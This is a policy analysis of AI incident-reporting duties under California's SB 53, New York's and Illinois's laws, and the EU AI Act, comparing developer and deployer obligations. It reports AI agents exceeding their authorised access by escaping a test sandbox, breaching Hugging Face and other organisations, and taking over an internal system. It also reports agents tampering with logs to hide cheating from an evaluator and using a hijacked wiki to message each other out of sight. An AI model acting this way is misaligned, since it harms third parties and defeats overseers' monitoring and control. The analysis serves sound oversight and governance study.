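Staff of the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection quoted this passage in analyses in July and September, and both times they presented the bill as putting it into effect. In the September analysis, they asked who would have to comply but discussed only which developers to include. The mandate seems to cover only developers because the experts' example did, and because the debate was about other issues.

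Much of that argument was about revenue. In early July the bill covered every developer above 10^26 operations. The committee then added a $100 million revenue threshold to spare startups, which would have also freed smaller frontier developers from reporting. In September legislators raised the threshold to $500 million but applied it only to the heavier duties, so every frontier developer again had to report. This history may explain the common error that the bill covered powerful models only if their developers had at least $500 million in revenue. Business groups made that error in a letter on the September text.

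The September amendments also narrowed what developers must report. The July version of the bill covered any theft of a frontier model's weights, even if no one was hurt, and loss of control that damaged only property. The committee had also wanted developers to report the first time a model reached one of their own thresholds for dangerous capabilities. The final law dropped that event and covers the other two only if they cause death or injury. A developer can detect a theft from its own servers and knows its own test results, but it is much less likely to know that a stolen model later injured someone. Legislators made these changes to meet opponents' concerns, and the developers' duty now depends more on information that other people hold.

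None of the letters the committee quoted asked for a duty on deployers. The business groups complained that the bill ignored downstream developers who modify models, but the remedy they wanted was a limit on the original developer's responsibility for modified models. The final text contains no such explicit limit. Anthropic, which supported the bill, praised its exemptions for smaller companies.

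### Reasons to bind only a few companies

The legislature wrote in its findings that it wanted to track the most advanced models "while avoiding burdening smaller companies behind the frontier". An earlier version of the bill included a finding that only developers spending hundreds of millions of dollars on training would cross the computing threshold, so the reporting duty would fall on companies that can afford it.

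Frontier developers also know the most about their models. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on implementing SB 53, describes the law as trusting these companies to manage risks and disclose their evidence, while government bodies verify their claims. One of its authors co-led the governor's expert group, so the account is sympathetic. It still concludes that California will need to ensure that enough information on serious incidents reaches the government.

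SB 53 also has admirers among free-market think tanks. Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow* commends it for choosing disclosure and incident reporting over rigid technical requirements, which leaves room for experiment. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) argues for mandatory transparency on the grounds that AI changes faster than detailed rules can follow. These are arguments against heavier regulation of developers, and they would apply about as well to a law that also collected short reports from deployers.

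A better argument for leaving deployers out is that critical safety incidents are so rare that a typical hospital or shop will never have one. The deployers in the invented example of a thousand incidents would spend their $40 million in a year that might not produce a single report. This is a strong reason not to make deployers search for such incidents, but a much weaker reason not to make them pass on the ones they already know about, since most would never have anything to pass on.

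### Harm in a customer's product

Suppose a warehouse company uses an AI agent, built on a frontier model, to direct its forklifts. The agent keeps sending commands after staff try to stop it, and a forklift crushes a worker's foot. This may well count as loss of control causing bodily injury under SB 53, although the law does not define loss of control. The warehouse company knows about the injury within minutes. The model's developer has at most a log of ordinary-looking commands, and does not have that log if its contract bars it from keeping customer data.

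If the warehouse company tells neither the developer nor the state about the agent, the developer never discovers the incident and its 15-day reporting period never starts. The company may have to report the injury to workplace safety inspectors, but they might treat it as a forklift accident. The Office of Emergency Services would then receive no report, even though nobody had violated SB 53.

Developers could narrow this gap by writing contracts that require business customers to tell them about injuries. SB 53 does not require such a clause, and a developer worried about lawsuits has some reason to leave it out.

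The state also has few ways to learn of incidents that go unreported. *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), criticises the law for lacking any systematic way to verify compliance. ARI expects enforcement to depend on media reports, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions. A whistleblower at the developer could expose an incident that managers had kept quiet, but not one that the developer had never heard about. The warehouse's staff could, but SB 53's whistleblower protections cover only certain employees of frontier developers.

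The gap matters less for the largest disasters. If an AI-assisted attack kills more than 50 people, the authorities will know about the deaths but will need evidence that a model was involved. The developer's logs are probably the best place to find it. SB 53 is therefore much better suited to mass-casualty events, and to models deceiving their developers, than to a single injury on a customer's premises.

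### New York and Illinois

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It gives developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, while California gives them 15 days. The version that New York's legislature first passed set penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, as the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection noted. Amendments then cut these maximums to $1 million and $3 million.

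CSIS found that California's SB 53 and New York's law impose obligations only on model developers. Illinois's SB 315 also requires frontier developers to report critical safety incidents and places no reporting duty on deployers. According to Ziosi, SB 53 inspired the New York and Illinois frameworks, which may explain why none of the three laws requires deployers to report.

A shorter deadline does little to close this gap. As the committee described New York's bill, the 72 hours start when the developer becomes aware of the incident. If the warehouse company told the developer about the crushed foot 40 days after the accident, the developer would have to report it to New York by day 43 and to California by day 55. If the company never told the developer, the developer wouldn't report it to either state.

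The three laws may also make developers report the same incident more than once. SB 53 allows the Office of Emergency Services to accept compliance with an equivalent federal rule in place of its own, but has no such provision for other states' laws. The extra paperwork is a minor burden for a handful of very large companies.

### Proposals for change

Pressure for stricter rules grew in California during 2026. In September, Kuang (2026) reported in *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies* that the governor had revived parts of the bill he vetoed in 2024, including a "kill switch", in response to alarm over rogue AI incidents. In November, the governor's office announced the next steps towards mandatory safety standards and oversight in *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026).

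On 7 December 2026 Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who had chaired the privacy committee when it examined SB 53, introduced AB 1, a bill to strengthen that law. Her summary of the bill, *ASSURE Act AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement Act* (2026), starts from the premise that nobody can be sure whether any incident of the past year, including July's breach of Hugging Face, met SB 53's threshold for reporting. Much of what the public knows about recent losses of control comes from companies that chose to disclose them.

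The ASSURE Act would require developers to report more events, including the kinds of loss of control seen in the summer of 2026. They would have to report within 24 hours, or within one hour if lives were at imminent risk. State-assigned evaluators would work inside large frontier developers, where they might notice incidents that the company's own staff had missed or chosen not to disclose.

The California bill on third-party safety auditors would not extend the incident reporting duty to deployers. Washenko (2026), in *California bill would place third-party safety auditors in major AI companies*, reported that it would bring more companies under the state's rules, but this seems to refer to a new definition of a "large" developer. A developer would count as large if it spent more than $100 million a year on frontier AI research and development, instead of if it had revenue above $500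 million. A well-funded startup with few sales could then face the heavier duties, but as a frontier developer it already has to report critical safety incidents.

The bill's evaluators would not learn of the forklift accident either, unless the developer had some record of it. The bill would also let the Office of Emergency Services issue emergency orders to contain a critical safety incident or to disclose information about one. Such an order could help investigators, but only after somebody had told the office about the incident.

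Congress could change who must report in every state. A federal law could preempt SB 53, and even without preemption, California could accept reports made under a federal rule at least as strict as its own. If Congress copied SB 53's list of reporters and barred states from adding to it, deployers would have no duty to report critical safety incidents anywhere in the country. ARI objects to SB 53 as a federal standard because it considers the law's verification weak, but the lack of reports from deployers would be another reason to doubt that SB 53 is a good federal model.

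There are no official figures yet on how well the developer-only design works. California does not appear to have published any count of the reports it has received, and the duty to produce a yearly summary begins only on 1 January 2027. A low number in the first summary would be hard to interpret, because it could mean that critical safety incidents are rare, that the definition excludes most of the worrying ones, or that developers are not hearing about harm in their customers' products. The office could help distinguish these explanations by reporting how many incidents it learned of from the public rather than from a developer, but SB 53 does not require that breakdown.

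## The OpenAI and Hugging Face breach of July 2026: who saw it and who had to report it

In July 2026, OpenAI models that the company was testing for hacking ability left their test environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, an online platform where people share AI models and datasets. OpenAI was both the developer and the user of the models, so a developer-only law could apply to it, and SB 53 already required it to report critical safety incidents. But Hugging Face noticed the break-in first, and a California official later said that it fell below the threshold for a report.

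### Who knew what, and when

Most of the dates below come from the technical report on the breach that OpenAI published on 26 August. The "agents" are AI models that use tools to work through tasks with little human direction.

| Date (2026) | Event |
|---|---|
| 27 June | A monitoring tool alerts OpenAI to odd activity in its research network. Staff trace it to a hacking test and decide not to stop the test. |
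| 5 July | After another alert, staff find that agents have taken over an internal system, and shut that system down. |
| 7 July | The hacking tests resume. |
| 11–13 July | Agents compromise parts of Hugging Face's systems. |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack without knowing who was behind it. |
| 17 July | OpenAI, as a Hugging Face customer, asks whether the attack affected its data. |
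| 19 July | A new alert leads OpenAI to suspicious activity in its own network. |
| 20 July | The two companies compare evidence and link the attack to OpenAI's agents. |
| 21 July | OpenAI announces its models' role. |

OpenAI was worried about its own data when it contacted Hugging Face on 17 July. Three days later, OpenAI found out that its agents had carried out the breach.

Hugging Face had by then stopped the intrusion without help, as KQED reported in *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. It had also worked out that the attacker was an autonomous AI agent, but it could not say whose. Tracing it to OpenAI took evidence from both companies. OpenAI's staff found Hugging Face login credentials among files the agents had saved, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them because of the attack. Hugging Face had also found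 an OpenAI server name during its investigation.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* dates the first signs to May, when an internal team saw agents reach the internet without permission. OpenAI now concedes that some of these signs could have triggered an earlier response.

OpenAI's staff saw the activity but did not recognise how serious it was. A company testing its models' hacking skills expects to see activity that looks like hacking, which probably helps explain why staff let the test continue on 27 June. Hugging Face, by contrast, treats any outsider in its live systems as an incident. OpenAI could examine the evidence more easily than anyone else, but Hugging Face could more easily tell that something had gone wrong, and the least-cost detector is supposed to be good at both.

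### Outsiders as detectors

Relying on victims to detect incidents adds almost no work to an AI reporting scheme, because companies already look for intruders in their systems, but it fails when the victim isn't looking. In the spring of 2026, OpenAI agents took over a dormant German-language wiki that nobody was monitoring and used it for two months to pass messages to one another, leaving about 18,000 posts. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* credits outside researchers with the discovery and notes that neither OpenAI's monitoring nor the EU's AI Office had caught it.

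In other cases the developer knew first and was slow to tell anyone. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) describes how OpenAI discovered that one of its agents had breached the statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurer. OpenAI waited a month to tell the Australian government, then emailed a general public inbox. It later apologised and said it should have shared preliminary findings before finishing its internal investigation.

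A victim was the first to discover one of these three incidents, a group of researchers another, and a developer the third. If a law relied on only one type of party to detect incidents, authorities would have missed some of these or learned of them late, even if all three had been reportable.

### The breach under SB 53

Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, tested the breach against SB 53's definition of a critical safety incident within days of OpenAI's announcement. Three of the four categories require actual harm, and the breach fits none of them:

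- **Stolen or altered weights:** nobody stole the models' weights, and nobody was hurt.
- **Catastrophic harm:** the damage came nowhere near 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion.
- **Loss of control:** OpenAI did lose control of its agents, in the ordinary sense of the phrase, but this category also requires death or bodily injury.

That leaves deception of the developer, which has three conditions. All of them have to hold.

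The first condition is that the model deceived its developer to get around controls or monitoring. Arnold and Llerena thought one could argue that this had happened, since the agents had tried to pass a test with stolen answers. But the agents might only have been using every means available to solve the task, and nothing public in July showed whether they had tried to hide it. OpenAI's August report says that the models sometimes tried to erase or tamper with their outputs and message logs to hide their cheating from the evaluator. This aim was explicit in their chain of thought, the reasoning that a model writes out as it works. The case that the first condition was met now looks much stronger than it did in July, though a lawyer could still argue that fooling a test's grader is different from subverting a company's monitoring.

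Under SB 53, the deception must also have happened outside a test designed to provoke it. This exclusion is narrower than KQED's description of the law as expressly excluding the kind of test OpenAI was running. OpenAI designed the test to measure hacking skill on set tasks in a closed environment. As far as Arnold and Llerena could tell, OpenAI had not planned for an attack on a real company, so they consider this condition arguably met as well.

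The last condition, that the incident demonstrate a materially increased catastrophic risk, is the hardest to meet. The breach injured nobody and cost little, far short of mass casualties or a billion dollars of damage. But SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk includes unsupervised cyberattacks and escape from a developer's control, and these agents did both. OpenAI calls the breach the first known case of a group of automated agents acting offensively without authorisation. Still, meeting the condition requires arguing that a small attack demonstrates a greater risk of a very large one, and a developer that preferred not to report could defend that choice fairly easily.

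Arnold and Llerena mainly object that a developer often cannot know whether these conditions hold until it has investigated, although reports are meant to reveal such facts. The dates support their objection. If OpenAI discovered the incident on 20 July, a report was due by 4 August. OpenAI published its evidence of log tampering on 26 August, though it may have known sooner.

New York and Illinois use the same definition, so if their laws had been in force, it would have been just as doubtful whether the breach qualified. At the end of November, Fischer and Presta found that no AI breakout so far had clearly met the threshold.

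### The August hearing

On 10 August, the California Assembly's privacy committee held a hearing on the breach. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services, told the committee that the hack "did not meet the threshold" for a report, according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local. A spokesperson for the office later added that SB 53 is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident at an AI company reportable.

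Snow gave this view 16 days before OpenAI published its evidence that the models had tampered with logs. The office may have had private information, but it gave its conclusion before the facts most relevant to the deception category were public. Assemblymember Bauer-Kahan said at the hearing that it was unclear whether any company was complying with SB 53.

An SB 53 report is so short that the state would have learned little from one in any case. Arnold and Llerena list what they would have wanted to know, including how long the breach went undetected and whether similar incidents had happened before. OpenAI answered both questions in its voluntary report.

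But OpenAI also limited what the outside review could cover. It gave two research groups, METR and Redwood Research, access to study how the models behaved. Mission Local reported that the reviewers could look only at the 18 days from 26 June to 13 July, although OpenAI had noticed irregular activity in May. They also agreed not to assess the company's safeguards or how well it had investigated and fixed the problem, which are among the first things a regulator would ask about.

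### Would a duty on deployers have helped?

A reporting duty on deployers would have changed nothing in July, because the gap was in what the law makes reportable. Hugging Face was a victim of the breach and not a deployer, since it was neither using OpenAI's models nor offering them to anyone. OpenAI was using the models in its own work, so the duty would have applied to it, but it was already bound as their developer.

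Suppose California had kept an earlier draft's broader approach and made loss of control reportable even when nobody was hurt. OpenAI's staff had noticed two events that might have counted before the agents got into Hugging Face on 11 July. The deadlines would have been:

| What OpenAI noticed | Due within 72 hours | Due within 15 days |
|---|---|---|
| Activity behind the 27 June alert | 30 June | 12 July |
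| Takeover of an internal system, found on 5 July | 8 July | 20 July |

Both reports would have arrived before the attack on Hugging Face under New York's 72-hour deadline, but neither would have under California's 15-day deadline. A shorter deadline can therefore make a big difference once the law covers warning signs.

This assumes that staff would have recognised the events as reportable. That is doubtful for 27 June, when they decided the test could go on, but more plausible for 5 July, when they found an intruder with administrator-level access and shut the system down. It is also unclear what the Office of Emergency Services would have done with a report, though it might at least have asked why the tests resumed on 7 July.

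Another 2026 incident also supports a wider duty. Google's Gemini model hacked three companies while an outside laboratory was testing it. Fischer and Presta write that Google told the public nearly two months later, and only when a newspaper asked for comment. The laboratory was a deployer in the broad sense because it was using Google's model in its own work. A duty on deployers could have given the authorities a second source of information, if the law covered the event.

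Requiring victims to report would be awkward, because a company that has just been hacked may not know that an AI system did it. Hugging Face worked out that an AI system was responsible and published this within five days of the first compromise, though no AI law required it to. It could also have used SB 53's public reporting channel. An authority that received reports from both victims and developers could try to match them, as the two companies did on 20 July. That would work only if developers reported escapes even when they had not yet identified the victim.

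### Was it reportable in the EU?

A separate EU rule, Article 55 of the AI Act, requires providers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office "without undue delay". OpenAI reported the Hugging Face breach to the office, though whether it had to is disputed.

*The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) concludes that the breach was reportable but that future incidents may not be. Fischer and Presta are less sure that even this breach was reportable. The Act defines a serious incident by its results, and the breach caused no death or injury, no disruption of critical infrastructure, no infringement of fundamental rights and arguably no serious harm to property. Commission guidance includes cybersecurity breaches among serious incidents, but it is not binding.

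OpenAI has also signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, which gives signatories five days to report a cybersecurity breach and fifteen to report serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment. The July events fit the cybersecurity category fairly well, because the agents broke into another company and took data. The German wiki case fits much less well, because nobody has shown that the agents stole anything or did measurable harm there. The Next Web points out that there is no obvious deadline for reporting unintended model behavior that causes no concrete damage.

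Commentators also disagree about whether the Act covers these models. OpenAI says that an internal research model it never meant to release was mainly responsible for the breach. Küsters, in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, argues that the breach probably falls outside the reporting rules because Article 2(8) of the Act exempts testing before a model goes on the market. But Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, argues more generally that the Act may cover models that a company never releases.

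If Küsters is right, the exemption covers the incidents that only the developer is likely to understand. An unreleased model has no outside deployers who could report in the developer's place. This seems a good reason to read the exemption narrowly, but the Commission and the courts have not yet settled how to read it.

The EU duty gave the regulator a starting point. According to Fischer and Presta, the AI Office judged OpenAI's disclosure insufficient and opened an investigation. In October, Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the inquiry also covered Anthropic. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that by late November the Commission was asking both companies how many incidents there had been, where these had affected the EU and what the companies had changed since. The Commission still had to ask for a count, which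 suggests that it does not trust its existing reports to be complete.

The Commission can request information from these providers. Since August 2026 it has been able to fine them up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, including for supplying incomplete information. SB 53's maximum penalty is $1 million per violation.

### Incidents that came out later

In July, KQED asked how often models in development had gone rogue at companies that chose not to mention it. Nobody in the California or federal government could answer. Anthropic and Meta gave part of the answer within weeks, when they voluntarily disclosed cases, neither covered by SB 53, in which their own models had got into outside organisations' systems during testing.

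The German wiki incident became public in September. OpenAI confirmed it on the 5th, and Reuters had established that the company's leadership knew about it weeks before saying anything. OpenAI then filed a report with the Commission, which would not say when it received the report. Without that date, outsiders cannot judge whether OpenAI met the Act's only timing requirement.

The same month, the Commission confirmed that OpenAI had filed no formal report on another incident, known as "RubyGems", though the AI Office knew about it and was in contact with the company. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* (2026) adds that the Act is not entirely clear about how severe an incident must be before the duty applies. OpenAI reported two incidents to the EU but not this third one, and an outsider cannot tell whether it broke the law or interpreted an unclear threshold in its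 own favour.

### OpenAI's proposal for SB 53

On 21 August OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, which it had lobbied against the year before. OpenAI wants developers to monitor frontier models for serious incidents during training and evaluation. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* that the company defines such incidents as conduct that could get past a third party's security controls and compromise that party's confidential information.

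A duty to monitor would fill a gap in SB 53, which does not generally require developers to look for incidents. OpenAI's definition fits the Hugging Face breach, but it fits the warning signs poorly, because the system the agents took over on 5 July belonged to OpenAI and not to a third party. The wiki would probably fall outside the definition too, if the agents touched nothing confidential. Monitoring alone does not produce reports, so the legislature would also have to add these events to the list of critical safety incidents.

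Arnold and Llerena would go much further. They want the duty to report to depend on whether an event would change what the government or the public understands about AI risk. Unexpected behaviour, signs of advanced ability in areas such as biology or hacking, and failures of a company's safeguards could all qualify. A test this open would bring in more reports, including some of little value, and companies would disagree about what counts as unexpected. Arnold and Llerena would address this partly by letting an agency adjust the list through rulemaking and partly by keeping the reporting burden low. Developers could report urgent incidents in phases, much as Wei and Heim suggest, and group the others into periodic reports.

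OpenAI's motives for seeking regulation have drawn some suspicion. In *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), one expert says new rules might protect the company's lead because competitors may struggle to absorb the costs. OpenAI says that securing its tests took substantial engineering work and delayed research. The expert's objection is fair when applied to expensive security and monitoring requirements, but weak when applied to reporting, because writing up an incident costs very little by comparison.

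### California's lawsuit

On 16 November California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in San Francisco over the breach. The suit relies on the state's Unfair Competition Law and public nuisance law, so the state can pursue it whether or not SB 53 required a report. Bonta alleges that the company "knowingly tested a dangerous product" without proper oversight and misled the public about it (Lecher, 2026, *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack*).

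California's complaint against OpenAI contains the best available figure on how many incidents stay out of public view when disclosure is voluntary. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), the complaint alleges that OpenAI acknowledged to investigators more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27. If so, OpenAI had disclosed at most about a third of them. No court has tested the allegation, and many of the undisclosed incidents may have been trivial. But OpenAI was under unusually close scrutiny in these months, so other developers may well have disclosed a smaller share.

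Even the state's legal powers have produced information slowly. Bonta's office served a subpoena on 30 September. By mid-November, according to the complaint quoted in Johnson (2026), *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*, the company had handed over "a smattering of publicly available information", blog posts, and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. An attorney general also has to know about an incident before issuing a subpoena, and here Hugging Face and OpenAI had already announced it.

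The suit could make other developers less willing to volunteer information, since it shows that a company can be sued over an incident it has described publicly. It could also encourage them to disclose more, because Bonta faults OpenAI for withholding information. The Commission has tried to make developers less wary of reporting. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* notes that, under the Commission's reporting template for these models, filing a report is not an admission of wrongdoing. SB 53 gives developers no such assurance.

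## The EU AI Act: providers report and deployers inform

The EU AI Act's high-risk rules cover uses such as hiring, lending and medicine. Their incident reporting duties fall mostly on the provider, the company that supplies the system under its own name. The provider must investigate and report serious incidents. A deployer, such as an employer, bank or hospital that uses the system, must pass on what it has found, and it takes over the provider's duties only if it cannot reach the provider. These duties are unlikely to bind anyone in practice before December 2027, because an amending law of July 2026 postponed most of the high-risk rules.

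### What each party has to do

Article 73, whose text appears in activeMind.legal's *Article 73*, requires the provider of a high-risk AI system to report any serious incident to the market surveillance authority (the national regulator for products on sale) in the country where it happened. A serious incident is a malfunction or other incident that directly or indirectly leads to one of four outcomes:

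- a death or serious harm to someone's health
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of obligations in EU law that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

Under the EU AI Act, a single serious injury must be reported, however the AI system caused it. California's SB 53 requires a report of a single injury only if it results from loss of control or from someone stealing or tampering with a model's weights.

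Article 26(5) requires the deployer to monitor the system according to the provider's instructions for use. If the deployer identifies a serious incident, it must immediately tell the provider, and then the authority and the importer or distributor, the firms that bring the system into the EU or resell it. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) explains that if the deployer cannot reach the provider, Article 73 applies to the deployer *mutatis mutandis*, with whatever changes its different role requires.

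Unlike SB 53, the Act also requires providers to look for problems by monitoring their systems after sale (Article 72). *Post-Deployment Accountability in AI Governance* (2026) breaks this duty down into ongoing surveillance, collecting performance data and updating the technical documentation. A provider that avoids reports by never checking its system would breach this duty. The deployer's monitoring is weaker because it follows instructions written by the provider. *The Law of Stop* points out that the Act gives the deployer no independent means of finding risks that remain when it follows those instructions. If the instructions for a hiring tool do not suggest comparing rejection rates between groups, a busy employer probably won't compare them.

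### A hiring tool that rejects disabled applicants

Suppose a Dutch software company sells a tool that scores CVs, and a German retailer uses it to choose whom to interview. The tool marks people down for gaps in employment. Many disabled applicants have gaps from long periods of treatment, so the tool rejects them far more often than others. EU law forbids employment discrimination against disabled people, and the Act lists hiring as a high-risk use.

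The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* gives similar examples, in which a recruitment system excludes people because of their gender or ethnicity. The draft treats the tool as an indirect cause of the harm if people at the retailer consider only the applications that passed the AI check, even though they make the final decision.

A rejected applicant may be the first to suspect a problem, but cannot see how the tool treated other applicants. As *The Law of Stop* sets out, the Act entitles applicants to know that an employer used a high-risk system on them and to get an explanation of its role in the decision. They can also complain to the authority, which only has to take the complaint into account.

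The retailer can see that only if it knows which applicants are disabled, and many people do not disclose a disability to an employer. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the amending law of July, should help a little. It lets deployers of high-risk systems process sensitive personal data to detect bias, in exceptional cases and with safeguards, which the original Act allowed only providers to do. The provider can compare results across all its customers, but it may have only CVs and scores to work with.

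In this invented case, the retailer's personnel department finds that the tool rejected 38 of the 40 applicants who had disclosed a disability and about half of the other applicants. The retailer still has to decide whether that is a serious incident. The European Commission's draft would make a breach of fundamental rights reportable only if it interferes with those rights significantly and "on a large scale", but the draft sets no numerical threshold. The Act itself sets no such test for this category. The Commission infers one because Article 73 concerns serious incidents and because it does not want authorities to receive many reports that need no action.

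Because of the scale test, a deployer may be unable to tell whether it has a serious incident. Forty applicants at one retailer may or may not count as a large scale. If 300 of the provider's customers have the same problem, the scale is clearly large, but only the provider can see that. A deployer that waits until it is sure it has a serious incident may therefore never tell anyone, and the provider would not receive the complaint that might have led it to check its other 299 customers.

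Suppose the retailer does treat its finding as a serious incident. The deadlines then run as follows:

| Day | What happens | Which deadline applies |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The retailer identifies the incident and stops using the tool. | It has 24 hours to tell the provider, under the draft guidance. |
| 1 | The retailer tells the provider, then the distributor and the German authority. | The provider's 15 days begin. |
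| 6 | The provider concludes that the tool probably caused the rejections. | Its report is due immediately. |
| 16 | The provider is still unsure of the cause. | Its report is due anyway. |

The last two rows are alternatives. The 15 days are an outer limit, so a provider that establishes a reasonable likelihood of a causal link on day 6 should not wait until day 16. If it needs more time to investigate, it can send an incomplete report and complete it later.

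The 15 days run from the day on which "the provider or, where applicable, the deployer" becomes aware of the incident, which leaves some doubt about whose awareness counts. Under the draft, a provider's deadline runs from the provider's own awareness, so the words about the deployer presumably apply only when the deployer has taken over the duty to report. On that reading, if the retailer told no one about its finding for three months, the provider would not be late. The retailer would have broken Article 26(5), but the authority could not act on the breach until it learned of it.

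Three kinds of incident have shorter limits:

| Type of serious incident | Latest day for the report |
|---|---|
| Most serious incidents | 15 days after becoming aware |
| A death | 10 days |
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| A "widespread infringement" that is also a serious incident | 2 days |

The Act's high-risk list also includes systems that rank emergency calls. If one of these ranked a heart attack as a minor complaint and the caller died, the provider would have to report the incident as soon as it suspected a link between the system and the death, and within 10 days at most.

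The hiring tool could well fall under the two-day limit. A widespread infringement is, roughly, one that harms the shared interests of people in at least two EU countries other than where it began, or one that a single company commits in at least three countries at once. If the provider searched its records after the retailer's call and found the same pattern in Austria, Belgium and France, it would probably have two days from then to report. The retailer could not have known that the shorter limit applied, because it sees only its own applicants.

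After reporting, the provider must investigate, assess the risk and correct the fault. It must tell the authorities before altering the system in any way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. Under the draft, such alterations include software updates, overwriting training data and modifying logs, so the provider should not retrain the tool on day 2 without telling the authorities and then investigate the new version. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* argues that the Act's requirements also suggest a need for a way to prove which version of a model was running, though the Act does not define one.

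The authority must take appropriate measures within seven days of receiving a report, notify the Commission, and pass reports about fundamental rights to the national bodies that protect those rights.

### When the provider does not answer

The European Commission's draft treats a provider as unreachable if it has not answered the deployer within 24 hours. The retailer would then have to report the incident itself. In principle it would also have to investigate, although it cannot look inside the tool, and the draft does not specify how much investigation the Commission would expect.

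The draft's list of ways a provider can be unreachable has one entry, failing to answer within 24 hours, followed by a bracketed ellipsis. The list does not cover a provider that sends only an automatic acknowledgement, as many software companies do. If that counted as an answer, the provider's duties might never pass to the deployer.

The 24-hour rule can also leave a deployer no time to meet the two-day limit. If the deployer takes a full day to write to the provider and waits another day for a reply, it becomes responsible for reporting just as the two days run out. It can avoid this by writing to the provider at once, or by sending the authority an incomplete report while it waits.

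Missing a deadline could lead to a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of turnover, the same maximum as for general-purpose models, according to Latham & Watkins' *European Commission publishes draft guidance reporting serious AI incidents*.

### Sectors that already have reporting rules

Many of the places where AI could do the most damage already have reporting rules. Article 73 mostly avoids duplicating them by narrowing its own duty to breaches of fundamental rights. The result differs by sector:

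| AI system | Rules for reporting an injury or outage | Does Article 73 cover rights breaches? |
|---|---|---|
| Medical device | Medical device rules | Yes |
| Power, water or transport infrastructure | Rules on critical infrastructure and cybersecurity | Yes |
| Lift or toy | Article 73, and perhaps the product's own rules as well | Yes |
| Machinery | Machinery rules, which the Commission must extend to AI by August 2028 | No |
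| Car or aircraft | The sector's own rules | No |

The European Commission's September 2025 draft lists machinery, along with lifts and toys, as a product whose maker might have to report the same incident twice. The Digital Omnibus has since moved machinery to the group of products that follow their own rules, and it directs the Commission to add requirements reflecting Articles 72 and 73 to those rules.

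One of the draft's examples could easily mislead a reader about which reporting rules apply. To illustrate indirect harm, the draft describes an AI system that misreads a medical image and leads a doctor to the wrong diagnosis. If that system is a medical device, as image-reading software usually is, its maker would report the patient's injury under the device rules. The maker would report under Article 73 only if the fault also breached fundamental rights, for example because the system kept missing the disease in patients of one ethnic group.

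An AI incident in a power grid can fall under more than one set of EU rules. EU cybersecurity law requires essential companies such as grid operators to send an early warning within 24 hours of learning of a significant incident, a fuller notice within 72 hours, and a final report a month after that. The draft gives the example of an AI system that decides which areas lose power in a shortage, using a stand-in for household income. The operator would report the outage under the sector's rules, and the AI Act would apply to the discrimination against poor households.

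But the duty to report the outage falls on the grid operator, which is the deployer. Article 73(9) narrows the AI Act's duty only where the *provider* is subject to equivalent reporting rules, and a software company that sells a load-balancing system to the grid may not be. The draft treats the whole sector as covered without making this distinction. On that reading, an AI system could black out a city and the AI regulator might never receive a report. The two-day limit for critical infrastructure would also apply to very few incidents. Keeping the AI Act's duty for providers that have no equivalent one would fit the wording of Article 73(9) better.

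Even where the narrowing works as intended, it scatters information about similar faults among several authorities. The Commission's draft reporting form partly makes up for this. Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #30* (2025) describes a field where the company lists its other reports on the same event, so the AI authority can at least learn that they exist. This helps only if the company files an Article 73 report.

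### Article 55: a developer-only rule in the same Act

Article 55, under which OpenAI reported July's Hugging Face breach, applies only to developers. It requires providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to track, document and report serious incidents. The Act presumes systemic risk if a model's training used more than 10^25 computing operations, a tenth of SB 53's threshold.

Article 55 has no counterpart to Article 26(5), so a company that builds a product on one of these models, or uses one at work, has no duty to tell the model's developer or the AI Office when something goes wrong. Answering customers' questions is not normally a high-risk use. If the German retailer used such a model for this and the model's advice led to a serious injury, possibly no one would have to report the injury unless the model's developer found out about it. SB 53 has the same gap, though the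 EU's definition of a serious incident would cover many more of these injuries.

The code of practice for these models allows two days to report disruption and ten to report a death, much like Article 73. It also sets deadlines for cybersecurity breaches and other serious harm. *Global AI Governance Overview* (2025) lists these deadlines and says the code also requires users and downstream companies to report incidents to the developer or the AI Office. That is doubtful, because a voluntary code cannot bind companies that have not signed it.

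The authorities' duties also differ. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) finds that the Act expressly requires authorities to take measures only after incidents involving high-risk systems. For general-purpose models, the Commission can choose whether to intervene, and providers must propose measures it could take.

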